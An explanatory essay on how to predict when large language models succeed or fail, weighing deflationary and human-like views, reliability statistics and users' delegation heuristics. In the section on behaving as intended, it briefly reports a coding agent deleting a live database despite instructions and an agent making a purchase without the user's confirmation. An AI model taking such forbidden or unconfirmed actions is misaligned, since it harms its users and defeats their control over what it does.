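# How to predict when large language models succeed or fail, and whether it helps to say they do not think

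## How language models work and what a user needs to predict

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs that their developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. People use them to draft letters, write software, check contracts and work on mathematical proofs. The quality of the results varies a great deal, often in ways that the difficulty of the task does not explain. Anyone who uses an LLM daily therefore has to predict how well it will do a task in order to decide whether to hand the task over and how closely to check the result. Most people base these predictions partly on what they think an LLM is. Some see it as a text predictor that does not think, and others as something closer to a colleague. It is easier to settle which view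 leads to correct predictions than which view is true, because a user can compare a prediction with the result.

### From prompt to answer

Suppose a user types: "An invoice lists 347 units at 28 euros each. What is the total?" Software first cuts this text into tokens, the units of text that an LLM reads and writes. A token is often a word or part of a word, and each has a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model receives these numbers, not the letters. The software also formats the question as a dialogue, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins.

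The model then does a long calculation to estimate the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The program picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer. Because of this randomness, asking the same question again can produce a different answer.

Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers used in this calculation. Few developers publish the details of training, but *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents every stage for a family of six open models. The largest has about 375 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. In the first stage, pretraining, it learned to predict the next token in 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages, including a large amount of synthetic text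 that the team generated. Pretraining used most of the computing power and gave the model most of its knowledge. In a shorter stage that followed, the model continued learning to predict the next token, but on more carefully chosen text and much longer documents.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example that shows why such a simple exercise teaches so much. If a document contains the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution, a model can continue it correctly only if it has some grasp of how multiplication works. At this point, though, the model only continues documents, so after the invoice question it might produce the total or four more questions for the same worksheet.

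Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant with a consistent manner and better problem-solving. Developers feed in dialogues and adjust the parameters to make helpful and accurate replies more likely. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is an increasingly important part of post-training. The model attempts a problem, an automatic check scores the outcome, and software adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The K2 Team used this method to train separate copies of its largest model for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (including declining to answer where appropriate). The copies practised in closed-off computer environments, with search engines and with simulated users. The team then merged them into one model and finished by training it on demonstrations.

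The researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says that through this kind of training models develop strategies that look like reasoning to people, such as splitting a problem into intermediate calculations. A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write out such steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, and Willison reports that nearly every major laboratory had followed by the end of 2025. Given the invoice, a reasoning model might write that 347 × 20 is 6,940 and 347 × 8 is 2,776, and then answer 9,716. The intermediate results help because they become part of the text from which the model computes its next token.

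An agent is an LLM that uses tools in a loop to pursue a task. The model writes a request, for instance to run a line of code. The surrounding software runs the code and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An agent could use a calculator for the multiplication, then open the original order, compare the quantities and pay the supplier. The model still writes one token at a time, and people disagree about whether that makes what the agent does "just next-token prediction".

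### Three things to predict

A user with an invoice might want to know whether LLMs usually get this sort of calculation right, or whether the model's answer of 9,716 is right. If an agent has access to the company's bank account, the user will also want to know whether it will pay this invoice and nothing else. The user could ask "Can I trust it?" in each case, but evidence that answers one of these questions may be almost no help with the others.

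Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow similar distinctions from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. Besides average accuracy, they measure whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, whether it copes with rewording and faulty tools, whether its stated confidence is informative, and how much harm its failures do. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

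Whether a model usually succeeds at a kind of task depends on its success rate, and a single trial is weak evidence of that rate. A model that is right 70% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time will both probably succeed on the first try, so one success barely helps the user tell them apart. Ten successes in a row are more informative, because the better model manages that about 60% of the time and the weaker one less than 3%. But even a model that fails one time in seven will pass twenty trials in a row almost 5% of the time, which is why *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns against reading an unbroken run of passes as a true success rate of 100%, or an unbroken run of failures as a rate of zero.

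An average success rate also doesn't show how consistently a model does each task. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and had each model try every task twenty times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts. If it had had a 66.5% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have passed about 3 in 10,000 tasks all twenty times. It actually passed 47.5% of them all twenty times. Its average therefore combines a large group of tasks that it does dependably with others that it does erratically or hardly ever. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B averaged 51.7%, but it passed only 10.9% of the tasks every time and 89.4% at least once, so its results varied on nearly four-fifths of the tasks. A user of Opus 5 can gain a lot by learning which tasks it does dependably.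 This would help a Qwen user much less, because Qwen's success depends so much on the particular attempt.

To judge whether a particular answer is right, a user therefore needs evidence about that answer. One possible source is the model's stated confidence. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help a user choose which answers to check. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether correct answers come with higher confidence than wrong ones. When confidence is uninformative, the user has to check the answer another way, which takes longer for a legal argument than for a multiplication.

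Predicting whether the model will behave as intended requires looking at its actions and the limits on them. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A good success rate is weak evidence that a model will behave as intended, because the harm from one deleted database can outweigh the benefit of hundreds of tasks done well. The researchers leave harm out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide such rare disasters.

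### The jagged frontier

With people, it is fairly safe to infer one ability from another. An accountant who can prepare a tax return can also add up a column of figures. This inference is less safe with LLMs, which can succeed at one task and fail at another that looks equally hard to people. This unevenness is usually called the jagged frontier. The phrase dates from 2023, when Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues used it in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* to describe an experiment with management consultants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence up to December 2025, lists expert-level science questions and code generation among the strengths of leading systems, and counting the objects in an image and recovering from basic errors in long tasks among their weaknesses.

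Jaggedness is a comparison with people. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, make this explicit by measuring how far a model's score lies from the human average:

z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

On a mathematics competition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2. The human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, so the model scored 1.99 standard deviations above average (z = 1.99), roughly in the top 3% of a strong human field. On a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2% (z = −1.02). Morris and colleagues measure jaggedness by how widely z varies across tasks, so a model that scored the same number of standard deviations below the human average on every task would have no jaggedness.

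Their figures also show how fast the boundary can move. The next version, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75% on the same kind of puzzle, above the human average, whereas its predecessor had scored well below it. The mathematics score rose only a little between versions. Such jumps happen partly because laboratories concentrate on whatever weakness is holding their systems back, as *The Shape of AI* (Mollick, 2025) discusses. A weak spot may persist for years and then disappear with one release, so last year's failure is poor evidence about this year's model. The idea of a jagged frontier is a good reason to distrust inferences from hard tasks to easy ones, but it does not by itself show where the weak spots are. A user needs some other basis for predicting performance on a particular task.

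### Five bases for prediction

An architecture-based prediction forecasts a model's behavior from how the model is built and run. For example, one might expect an LLM to have trouble with tasks that depend on spelling, because it receives tokens and not letters, and to vary in its answers, because the program picks tokens partly at random.

Training-based predictions instead start from what the model was trained on and rewarded for. A user would then expect an LLM to do well where text is plentiful or where an automatic check can score many attempts, as in mathematics and programming, and to do poorly where neither holds. These predictions can also be quite specific. For example, a user who knows that the K2 Team rewarded its model for declining some questions would expect it to decline those questions more often than a model without that training.

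The deflationary view is that LLMs do not think, understand or want anything, and are best described as text predictors or mathematical functions. People who hold this view often expect LLMs to fail on problems unlike anything in the training text. That expectation depends on the further assumption that a system that does not think can only repeat or recombine its training text.

On the human-like view, the best way to predict an LLM's behaviour is to treat it as a person or character with beliefs and aims. Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic defend a careful version of this view. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a user predicts what the model will do by asking what the Assistant would do. They say they are unsure how complete the account is.

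A user can predict how a model will perform from its track record, meaning its measured results on similar tasks, without any theory of the model. The prediction is less reliable when the tasks are not similar enough or the measurements are poor. Published scores for agents too often rest on a single run, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict usefulness in real work.

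### One system, several descriptions

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) gave a reason not to treat these as rival theories, of which at most one can be right. He considered how a person playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. From the physical stance, the person would trace the machine's electrical state through the laws of physics, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, they would follow the program and assume that it runs as written. From the intentional stance, they would assume that the computer has certain information and the goal of winning, and work out the best move. Even in 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent did best with the intentional stance. A player could refuse on principle to treat the machine as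 if it had goals, but would then have to accept losing to it. Dennett did not think this settled whether the computer really had beliefs. He saw the choice of stance as practical, and the same person could change stance when acting as opponent, programmer or repairman.

Predictions based on architecture or training take the design stance, and the human-like view takes the intentional stance towards LLMs. Predictions based on a track record are harder to classify, although Dennett says that people baffled by someone's behaviour may rely on patterns they have observed, which he counts as a kind of design stance. Much of the deflationary view is a refusal to take the intentional stance. Calling an LLM a mathematical function is accurate, but nobody can forecast its answer from that description without doing the calculation, which means running the model. Someone who holds this view therefore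 still has to base forecasts on the architecture, the training or the track record.

If all five views can describe the same system, we should compare the forecasts they yield. Dennett argues that supposing an animal has certain beliefs doesn't help predict its behavior unless we also suppose that it will act sensibly on them. Otherwise we can't rule out that it will do something "utterly stupid", and a supposition that rules nothing out has no predictive power. We can judge every view of LLMs the same way, by whether it ruled anything out in advance and whether it was right.

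Most importantly, the prediction must be made in advance. Afterwards, the same person may explain a wrong answer on the invoice by saying that the model only predicts text and cannot really multiply, or a right answer by saying that the training text was full of arithmetic. Either explanation could be correct, but a person ready to give both had not ruled out either result. A forecast that LLMs "sometimes make mistakes" is also uninformative, because hardly any result could contradict it.

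The best evidence for a view is therefore a correct forecast that someone wrote down before the result was known. An explanation given afterwards may be true, and may suggest a good forecast about the next model or task, but it has not yet passed any test. Often nobody wrote a forecast down, and the most anyone can do is infer what a person holding the view would probably have expected. That inference is weaker evidence, because whoever makes it already knows the result.

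## What follows from saying that a language model does not think

In 2020, before ChatGPT, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller stated the deflationary view carefully and committed to what it rules out, which makes it easier to judge. The debate about what LLMs can understand still draws on their paper.

### An octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, start from a definition of meaning. The form of language is whatever one can observe of it, such as marks on a page. Its meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language:

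M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, I is the set of things people intend to communicate, and M contains every pair (e, i) in which the expression e can convey the intent i. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. Someone who hears "Open the window!" understands it by working out what the speaker wants done to which window. Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean a system that learns only by predicting strings of text. Its training data contains many expressions but no intents, so they conclude that it cannot learn M from any amount of text.

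Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that after similar messages. A may well be satisfied, since she makes sense of the reply herself. Later, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, and Bender and Koller argue that its answer would reveal that it is not B.

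In 2021 Bender and three co-authors gave the position its popular name. A "stochastic parrot" strings pieces of language together according to how they tend to combine, partly at random and without reference to what they mean. Bender still held this view at a public debate in March 2025, where, according to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), she described the systems as "automation" and argued that a chatbot's output makes sense only because the people reading it interpret it. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, gave the milder advice to keep stepping back and remembering how the system works. He argued that someone who asks a model who first walked on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to follow that question in the sort of text people write.

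The security researcher Halvar Flake gives a mathematical version in *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025). Each token corresponds to a point in a space with n dimensions, so a text is a path through that space. If the model can take in c tokens at once, and we fix its random choices, it is a function

(ℝⁿ)ᶜ → (ℝⁿ)ᶜ

that takes the last c points of a path and moves the path one step on. Flake finds it as strange to ask whether this function has values, or might wake up, as to ask the same of a weather simulation. He also thinks that dropping such language makes safety problems clearer. People who worry that an agent will turn on its owner could say instead that they cannot put a limit on how often the function produces harmful sequences. We can calculate the probability of any one sequence, he notes, but we have no way to add up the probabilities of all the harmful ones. Trying them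 one by one is hopeless. With a vocabulary the size of K2-Horizon's, there are about 10⁵⁴ possible texts of just ten tokens.

### A guard against trusting too much

Bender draws practical advice from her view. She titled her 2024 talk *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, and at the 2025 debate she urged people to refuse synthetic text in education, health care and law, where she considers it worse than nothing.

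*A Vaccine for Anthropomorphism of AI*, from the business-education site Commoncog, defends a deflationary explanation as useful without claiming that it is accurate. The author's father had been asking ChatGPT for political opinions and taking them seriously. The author found that saying "it's just autocomplete" does not help in such cases, because people compare ChatGPT with the autocomplete on their phones and decide that it must be something better. If told "it's just pattern matching", they reply that humans match patterns too.

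The author therefore tells a longer story, in which words are like stars and arrows between the stars stand for relationships between words. During training, people wrote lists of the best places to visit in London or Tokyo. When a user asks about Bali, the model moves the arrows it learned from those lists to the part of the sky around Bali and produces a similar list. According to the story, none of this is thinking. The author adapted the story from Karpathy, who suggests treating a chatbot's answer as roughly what the average person hired to write its training examples would say.

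Commoncog concedes that the story is inaccurate and does not help anyone use LLMs better. The story is meant to prevent one kind of mistake. The author has tried it only on the father and a few friends, so there is little evidence that it works. It may well work, though, because someone who stops treating a chatbot as an oracle will probably check more of its answers. But the story lowers trust in all the answers and does not help anyone decide which ones deserve it. The author also says that ChatGPT could not possibly give correct directions from Taoyuan airport to a flat in Taipei, but that depends on whether it has access to a map, which the story does not mention. Karpathy warned that his description fits less well where reinforcement learning is involved, and developers now rely on it more.

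Researchers may also benefit from dropping human comparisons. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) argues that these comparisons are often useful but can hold research back. For example, they can lead people to assume that tests designed for humans are right for LLMs. Giving up that assumption improves prediction because it discourages people from inferring one ability from another, as they would with a person.

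### The missing premise

Flake and Bender both deny that LLMs understand anything, but they would give a new user opposite advice. Flake writes that LLMs already solve many problems no earlier program could, expects the number to keep rising for a while, and thinks LLMs might matter as much as electrification. Bender's pessimism must therefore come from something other than the view they share.

We cannot conclude that a language model will fail at a task just because it does not think. A pocket calculator does not think either, and nobody expects it to get 347 × 28 wrong. We also need the premise that the task requires thinking, or something else the model lacks. People often leave this premise out, perhaps because it seems too obvious to mention, but the prediction depends on it.

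Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that saying a model is only multiplying matrices, or only predicting the next token, doesn't help us predict what it will write, because we could say the same whatever it wrote. They discuss the Sally-Anne task, which tests whether someone can track another person's mistaken belief. Sally puts away an object, Anne moves it while Sally is out, and the question is where Sally will look. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that "it only predicts tokens" doesn't imply that a model will pass the standard version and fail when someone changes the details. That prediction comes from the hypothesis that the model matches superficial patterns. A next-token predictor might do that, or it might have learned to track what characters believe, which would also help it predict text. Grunewald (2023) had already objected in *Against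 LLM Reductionism* that calling LLMs "just" autocomplete brings in further claims, such as that they can only memorize, which are false or at least not obviously true.

Four premises are common:

| Premise added to "it does not think" | What it would forbid | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot connect words to the world | Useful help in a new physical situation; on Bender and Koller's account, also simple sums | Fluent small talk |
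| It produces one word at a time, so it cannot plan | A line of verse built from the start to reach a particular rhyme | Text in which each word follows easily from those before |
| It cannot go beyond its training text | Solutions to problems unlike any in that text | Any answer it could copy or adapt |
| It does not care about truth | A consistent preference for a true statement over a more common false one | Being right whenever the common statement is true |

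These premises are independent, so evidence against one does not refute the others. For example, a system might plan its rhymes and still be indifferent to truth.

The premise that a language model is indifferent to truth is quite plausible for a model fresh from pretraining, which has learned to predict what people write. People mention black sheep more often than their numbers would justify, as *To Dissect an Octopus* (Michael, 2020) points out, and "pigs fly" may be a more common phrase than "pigs walk". Michael also describes an experiment by Allyson Ettinger on BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks. BERT's top guess for "A robin is a ___" was "bird", but its top two guesses for "A robin is not a ___" were "robin" and "bird". *ChatGPT is bullshit* also starts from indifference to truth. But a model that is indifferent to truth can still give true answers, because the common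 answer is usually the true one and post-training that rewards correct answers makes them more likely.

The claim that a model cannot go beyond its training text is harder to test, because someone has to decide how different a problem must be to count as new. Changing the names in a familiar puzzle is not enough. Grzankowski and colleagues say that critics must explain what change would be enough, and add that people also do better on problems whose wording they have seen before.

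### Three plus five

Bender and Koller committed to a premise and tried two examples on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. For the bear example, they wrote a short scene in which a man called Robinson asks a survivalist for help, and printed the first five continuations. In one, the survivalist recommends punching the bear with a stick and then running to the store. In another, he suggests strapping the sticks to one's chest. Bender and Koller concluded that GPT-2 had learned which words go with bears and sticks but not what any of them meant.

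They then asked GPT-2 to continue the words "Three plus five equals". It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They wrote that sums like this were "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. This forecast is unusually useful here because it names a task and a class of systems, and any system in that class could prove it wrong by doing the task.

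GPT-3 did so almost immediately. It was much larger than GPT-2, but OpenAI had trained it on the same sort of task. In the month Bender and Koller's paper appeared, Michael wrote in a post that the blogger Gwern Branwen had tried several of the paper's prompts on GPT-3. It got the sums right and, after some coaxing, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. On longer sums it often failed to carry a 1. That looks like a half-learned method, though a model that had memorized single-digit sums and applied them column by column would make the same mistake.

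Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, thinks the forecast failed because it overlooked how much a learner can infer by preferring simple explanations. He compares the octopus to early astronomers, who could only watch lights move across the sky. Many theories fitted what they saw, and a preference for simplicity helped them choose. Similarly, the rule for addition is much shorter than a list of every sum that people have written down, so a learner trained to predict all those sums may learn the rule.

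"Next-token predictor" describes GPT-2 and GPT-3 equally well, so nobody could have used it to tell which of them could add. Predictions based on the training process are limited in a similar way. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) notes that models that predict text better are more useful on average, but that people largely cannot use this measure to predict when a particular ability will appear.

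Defenders of the octopus argument say the examples were never meant as a pass-or-fail test. In an online discussion of the paper, Bender said the thought experiment was meant "to show what is missing in O's [the octopus's] (and thus modern LM's) input". Michael adds that the bear stood for any new situation that calls for creative thinking. GPT-3, by contrast, may have been recalling official advice to hikers, and only after Branwen had worded the prompt carefully. On this reading, the claim is that a text-only system would fail some sufficiently sensitive test. No number of passed tests could refute that claim, and it doesn't help a user decide what to do. Michael accepts that the claim is then very narrow, and warns skeptics against using it as an excuse to ignore any result they dislike. The defence works better for the bear than for the sums, because Bender and Koller did say that a pure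 LM could not do the sums.

GPT-2's failures were already weak evidence. It was trained to continue web pages, and web pages contain many wrong sums. The continuation that began with "seven" turned into a conversation between Elsa and Olaf from the film *Frozen*. Michael calls such a test "out-of-task", since a perfect predictor of web text would fail it too. A user who wants to know whether a model can add should make sure that the model has been asked to add, which post-training has made much easier.

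Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has also taken most current models outside Bender and Koller's argument. They exempt systems whose training includes something beyond form, and they accept that even unit tests, short pieces of code that specify what a program should output, could provide a weak connection between code and what it does. Reinforcement learning provides many such connections. Gemini 2.5 Pro's strong result in competition mathematics therefore does not refute their claim about models trained only on form, nor does their claim imply that Gemini will fail. At the 2025 debate, Bender still based her argument on LLMs being trained only on the form of words. Anyone applying that argument to current assistants would have to show that rewards for correct results teach a model nothing about what the words refer to.

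Bender and Koller consider programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. They say that if these programs ever matched ones trained on real translations, that would seem to contradict their conclusion about meaning. But they add that one could instead accept that accurate translation does not require understanding. Anyone who accepts this can keep the conclusion, but can no longer use it to predict bad translations.

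The argument still supports a narrower and more useful point about missing information. Bender and Koller imagine training a model on English text and photographs, with nothing linking the two, and then asking it how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They call the test ridiculous because nothing in the training shows which words go with which parts of a picture. A user can apply the same reasoning without deciding whether models think. An LLM cannot reliably report how many boxes are in a warehouse this morning unless the number is in the prompt or the model can look it up with a tool.

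### One word at a time

An LLM produces its answer one token at a time, and people often infer from this that it cannot plan. Rhyme is a convenient test, because a writer who ignores the rhyme until the last word of a couplet will often find that no rhyming word fits. Poets usually think of the word earlier and build the line towards it.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic looked for signs of this inside one of their Claude models. They studied features, which are patterns of activity in the network that correspond to recognizable concepts. The economist Scott Cunningham describes the result in a passage quoted in *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, & Co* (2025). The first line ended in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. The model then wrote a line that led up to the rhyme. To test whether the "rabbit" feature influenced the writing, the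 researchers suppressed it, and the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

Claude does generate text one token at a time, contrary to what Cunningham concludes, but the calculation that produces one token can also represent a word several tokens later. The economist Brad DeLong, who quotes Cunningham, objects that LLMs are still much too simple for words like "planning" to be useful. Even if we don't call it planning, Claude wrote a line whose opening depends on its ending, which the premise was supposed to rule out. If "planning" means something more than that, it may still be true that Claude cannot plan, but we can't use that to predict whether it can write couplets. The study also provides little evidence about longer plans, since a model that can prepare a rhyme half a dozen words ahead may still organize a month's work badly.

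The study measured how a model works, whereas the slogan "one word at a time, so no planning" is a guess about what happens inside the model, based on a fact about its output. Another Anthropic study, described in Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, shows how far off such guesses can be. It examined how Claude predicts where a line will break in a page of text. A line break is a token, so this is literally next-token prediction. Claude has to keep track of how many characters are on the current line and compare the count with the usual line length. It represents these numbers as positions along a helix, a spiral curve, in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by a kind of rotation. The phrase "predicts the next token" gives no hint of this mechanism. Users can't carry out such measurements themselves, and asking Claude how it predicts line breaks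 would not reveal the helix. But they can ask whether a confident statement about what an LLM can't do is based on measurements of how the model works.

### What the replies establish

Alexander uses the line-break study in a broader argument that calling an LLM "just a next-token predictor" confuses levels of description. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is not thinking about either. According to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience, brains also learn by constantly predicting what the senses will report next. Alexander considers this a close, though not exact, counterpart of pretraining. People don't feel that they are predicting anything when they carry a 1 in addition, and he sees no reason to expect what happens inside an LLM to resemble its training task.

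This shows that we can't infer how a model works from how it learned, but it doesn't show that a model has learned any particular thing well. Alexander suggests that at the level of thoughts, both humans and AIs display "good, normal thinking". The evidence about line breaks is far too narrow to establish that, and a user who relied on it to predict performance in general would do no better than one who relied on "it's just autocomplete". Alexander accepts that some differences between people and LLMs matter, and attributes them to what each learned to predict. This gives users a prediction based on training that they can test.

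Downes, Forber and Grzankowski reach a similar conclusion in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024). They compare the slogan to the attempt to explain all of evolution from the point of view of the gene, and argue that both reductions lose important explanations. Goedecke accepts Flake's description of LLMs as predictors of language sequences, but the title *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs* suggests disagreement with Flake's advice about which words to use.

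*Deflating Deflationism* disputes the argument that talk of beliefs or reasoning is superfluous once we know that a model multiplies matrices. Grzankowski and colleagues say this argument works only if the mental and mechanical explanations compete and the mechanical one is better. Most people see no conflict between explaining someone's behavior by what they believe and explaining it by what their neurons do. The mechanical explanation is simpler, since it mentions no beliefs, but it is less informative. If we say a model passed the Sally-Anne task because it can track beliefs, we expect it to pass other tests of that ability.

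Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge that critics have found models failing such tests after small changes in wording, as the pattern-matching hypothesis predicted. They reply that one failure does not prove that an ability is absent. People also fail at things they can do, when they are distracted or the question is misleading. For example, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. This is a fair reply to someone who denies that LLMs have any mental abilities, but it is less useful to the user, whose invoice total is equally wrong whether the model can't multiply or can multiply and made a mistake. The distinction matters mainly for deciding what to try next, since clearer wording or a second attempt may be enough if the model has the ability, while the user needs a calculator if it doesn't.

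## The rules of thumb that regular users rely on

In *Here's how I use LLMs to help me write code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) calls LLMs "fancy autocomplete", though he had been getting good code out of them for more than two years. He also suggests picturing an LLM as an over-confident colleague who looks things up very quickly, and so he expects confident mistakes. He warns that some will be mistakes no colleague would make, such as using a software library that doesn't exist. He would immediately stop trusting a person who did that, but he advises against judging a model the same way. Most of the rules that regular users recommend are based on how models are trained, how the software works and what has gone wrong before, so people who disagree about whether LLMs think can follow the same rules.

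### Delegate what you can check cheaply

Many users recommend giving a model work that is easier to check than to do, because a user who can quickly spot a bad result loses little by trying. Willison says that testing whether code works is the one job a programmer can't hand to the machine. In March 2025 he wanted a web page showing the history of each of his small software tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote one script to collect the data and another to build the page. Willison never read the first script. He looked at its output, saw that it had cut the web addresses short, and asked for a correction. The page took 17 minutes and cost 61 cents.

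The next step of the same project shows how checking only that a page is online can miss a problem. Willison asked Claude Code to make GitHub, which hosts his site, rebuild the page automatically. The new page appeared online, but he noticed that GitHub was running two publishing jobs, and suspected that the page was right only because the new job had happened to finish after the old one. He found the cause himself, in a settings menu.

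Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, gives one reason people miss such problems. Programmers working without AI have to understand unfamiliar code before they can change it successfully, but when an agent's change has already passed the automatic tests, nothing forces the reviewer to understand it.

### Weigh the cost of checking against the cost of a mistake

Birgitta Böckeler of the software consultancy Thoughtworks says programming with LLMs is constant risk assessment. In *I still care about the code* (2025), she considers three factors. The likelihood of an error depends on the difficulty of the problem, the quality of the tools and whether the model has the information it needs. The impact of the error depends on what the software is for, and the chance of noticing it depends on review and other safeguards. She suggests that programmers imagine being on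 call for the application and ask themselves when they would be happy to release a change of 1,000 or 5,000 lines. In a later interview with Olimpiu Pop, she uses the same three factors to decide how closely to supervise an agent.

Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor at the University of Pennsylvania, decides whether to delegate a task by comparing times. In *Management as AI superpower*, from his newsletter One Useful Thing, he weighs how long the task would take the user against how long it takes to request and check the model's version, given the model's chance of success. He says that if a task takes an hour and checking takes thirty minutes, a user should delegate it only when success is very likely. But his own reasoning gives a lower threshold, since delegation breaks even at a 50% chance of success if we ignore the time spent on the prompt.

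Mollick also applies the method to GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic professional tasks, which took human experts seven hours on average. Expert judges rated GPT-5.2's work as good as a human expert's or better 72% of the time, and checking took about an hour. He estimates that trying the model first, and doing the task oneself if it fails, would save three hours per task. These figures imply a saving of about four hours (0.72 × 7 − 1), so he presumably allowed about an hour for prompting. He assumes that the check catches every failure. He also equates matching an expert with being good enough to use, though a user might accept something worse or need something better.

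Adding Böckeler's other two factors gives a fuller calculation:

expected gain = pV − C − (1 − p)[dR + (1 − d)L]

Here p is the chance of a right answer, V the time it saves and C the cost of checking. If the answer is wrong, the check catches the error with probability d, and the user pays R to redo the work. Otherwise the user pays L, the loss from an unnoticed error. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that the model is right 90% of the time, a right answer saves 60 minutes and redoing the work costs 20:

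| Check | C (minutes) | d | L (minutes) | Expected gain (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and effective | 10 | 0.95 | 600 | 39 |
| Short and ineffective | 10 | 0.3 | 600 | 1 |
| Longer and effective | 20 | 0.95 | 600 | 29 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 600 | −6 |
| None, with little at stake | 0 | 0 | 20 | 52 |

The model is equally accurate in every row, so the user needs more than its success rate to decide whether to delegate. A check that takes twice as long but catches nearly every error is well worth doing when ten hours are at stake, whereas the user does best not to check at all when only 20 minutes are at stake. The result is an average, though, so it can be positive even when there is a small chance of disaster.

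Users can also change these quantities. Edward Yang, who blogs as ezyang (2026), suggests ways to lower the stakes for the programming tool tlparse, such as keeping untested features separate from stable ones and letting people return to an earlier version. He also says a review can be useful without covering every line. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* recommends giving an agent written guidance and automatic checks, so that it makes fewer errors and corrects many of the rest before a person looks. In the formula, guidance raises p and automatic checks raise d.

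### Karpathy's verifiability rule

The value of p is usually the hardest to guess. Karpathy's *Verifiability* (2025) offers a rule for estimating where it will be high. He argues that in the 1980s, the best way to forecast which jobs computers would change was to ask whether someone could specify the work as exact steps, as with typing or bookkeeping, because programmers could automate only what they could spell out. Neural network developers instead specify a goal, and training searches for parameters that meet it. Karpathy concludes that the best predictor is now whether a program can verify the result.

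A model can practise a task if the environment is resettable, so that the model can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automatic process can score each attempt. Fixing a bug meets all three conditions. Software restores the faulty program, the model tries a repair, and tests check whether the program now works. The developer can repeat this thousands of times. Choosing a company's strategy is different because nobody can rerun the year, each attempt takes months, and people may still disagree afterwards about whether the choice was right.

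Models improve fastest at verifiable tasks because training doesn't need a person to write or grade each example. They can also discover methods that are not in any example, so Karpathy expects they may surpass the best experts. On other tasks, models improve by imitating what people have written, or when skills learned elsewhere happen to carry over.

Karpathy put mathematics and code in the fast group, and creative work, strategy and tasks needing common sense in the slow group. About a year later, One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026) reported that AI had gone from terrible to superhuman at mathematics problems but was still quite bad at long-form writing. That fits the forecast, though mathematics was already improving quickly when Karpathy made it.

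The rule also suggests which flaws to look for. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, complains that agents write code that works but is bloated, repetitive and brittle. He thinks this is probably because training doesn't reward elegance, or doesn't reward it well enough. Training rewards programs for passing tests, so a user should expect more trouble with qualities that the tests don't measure.

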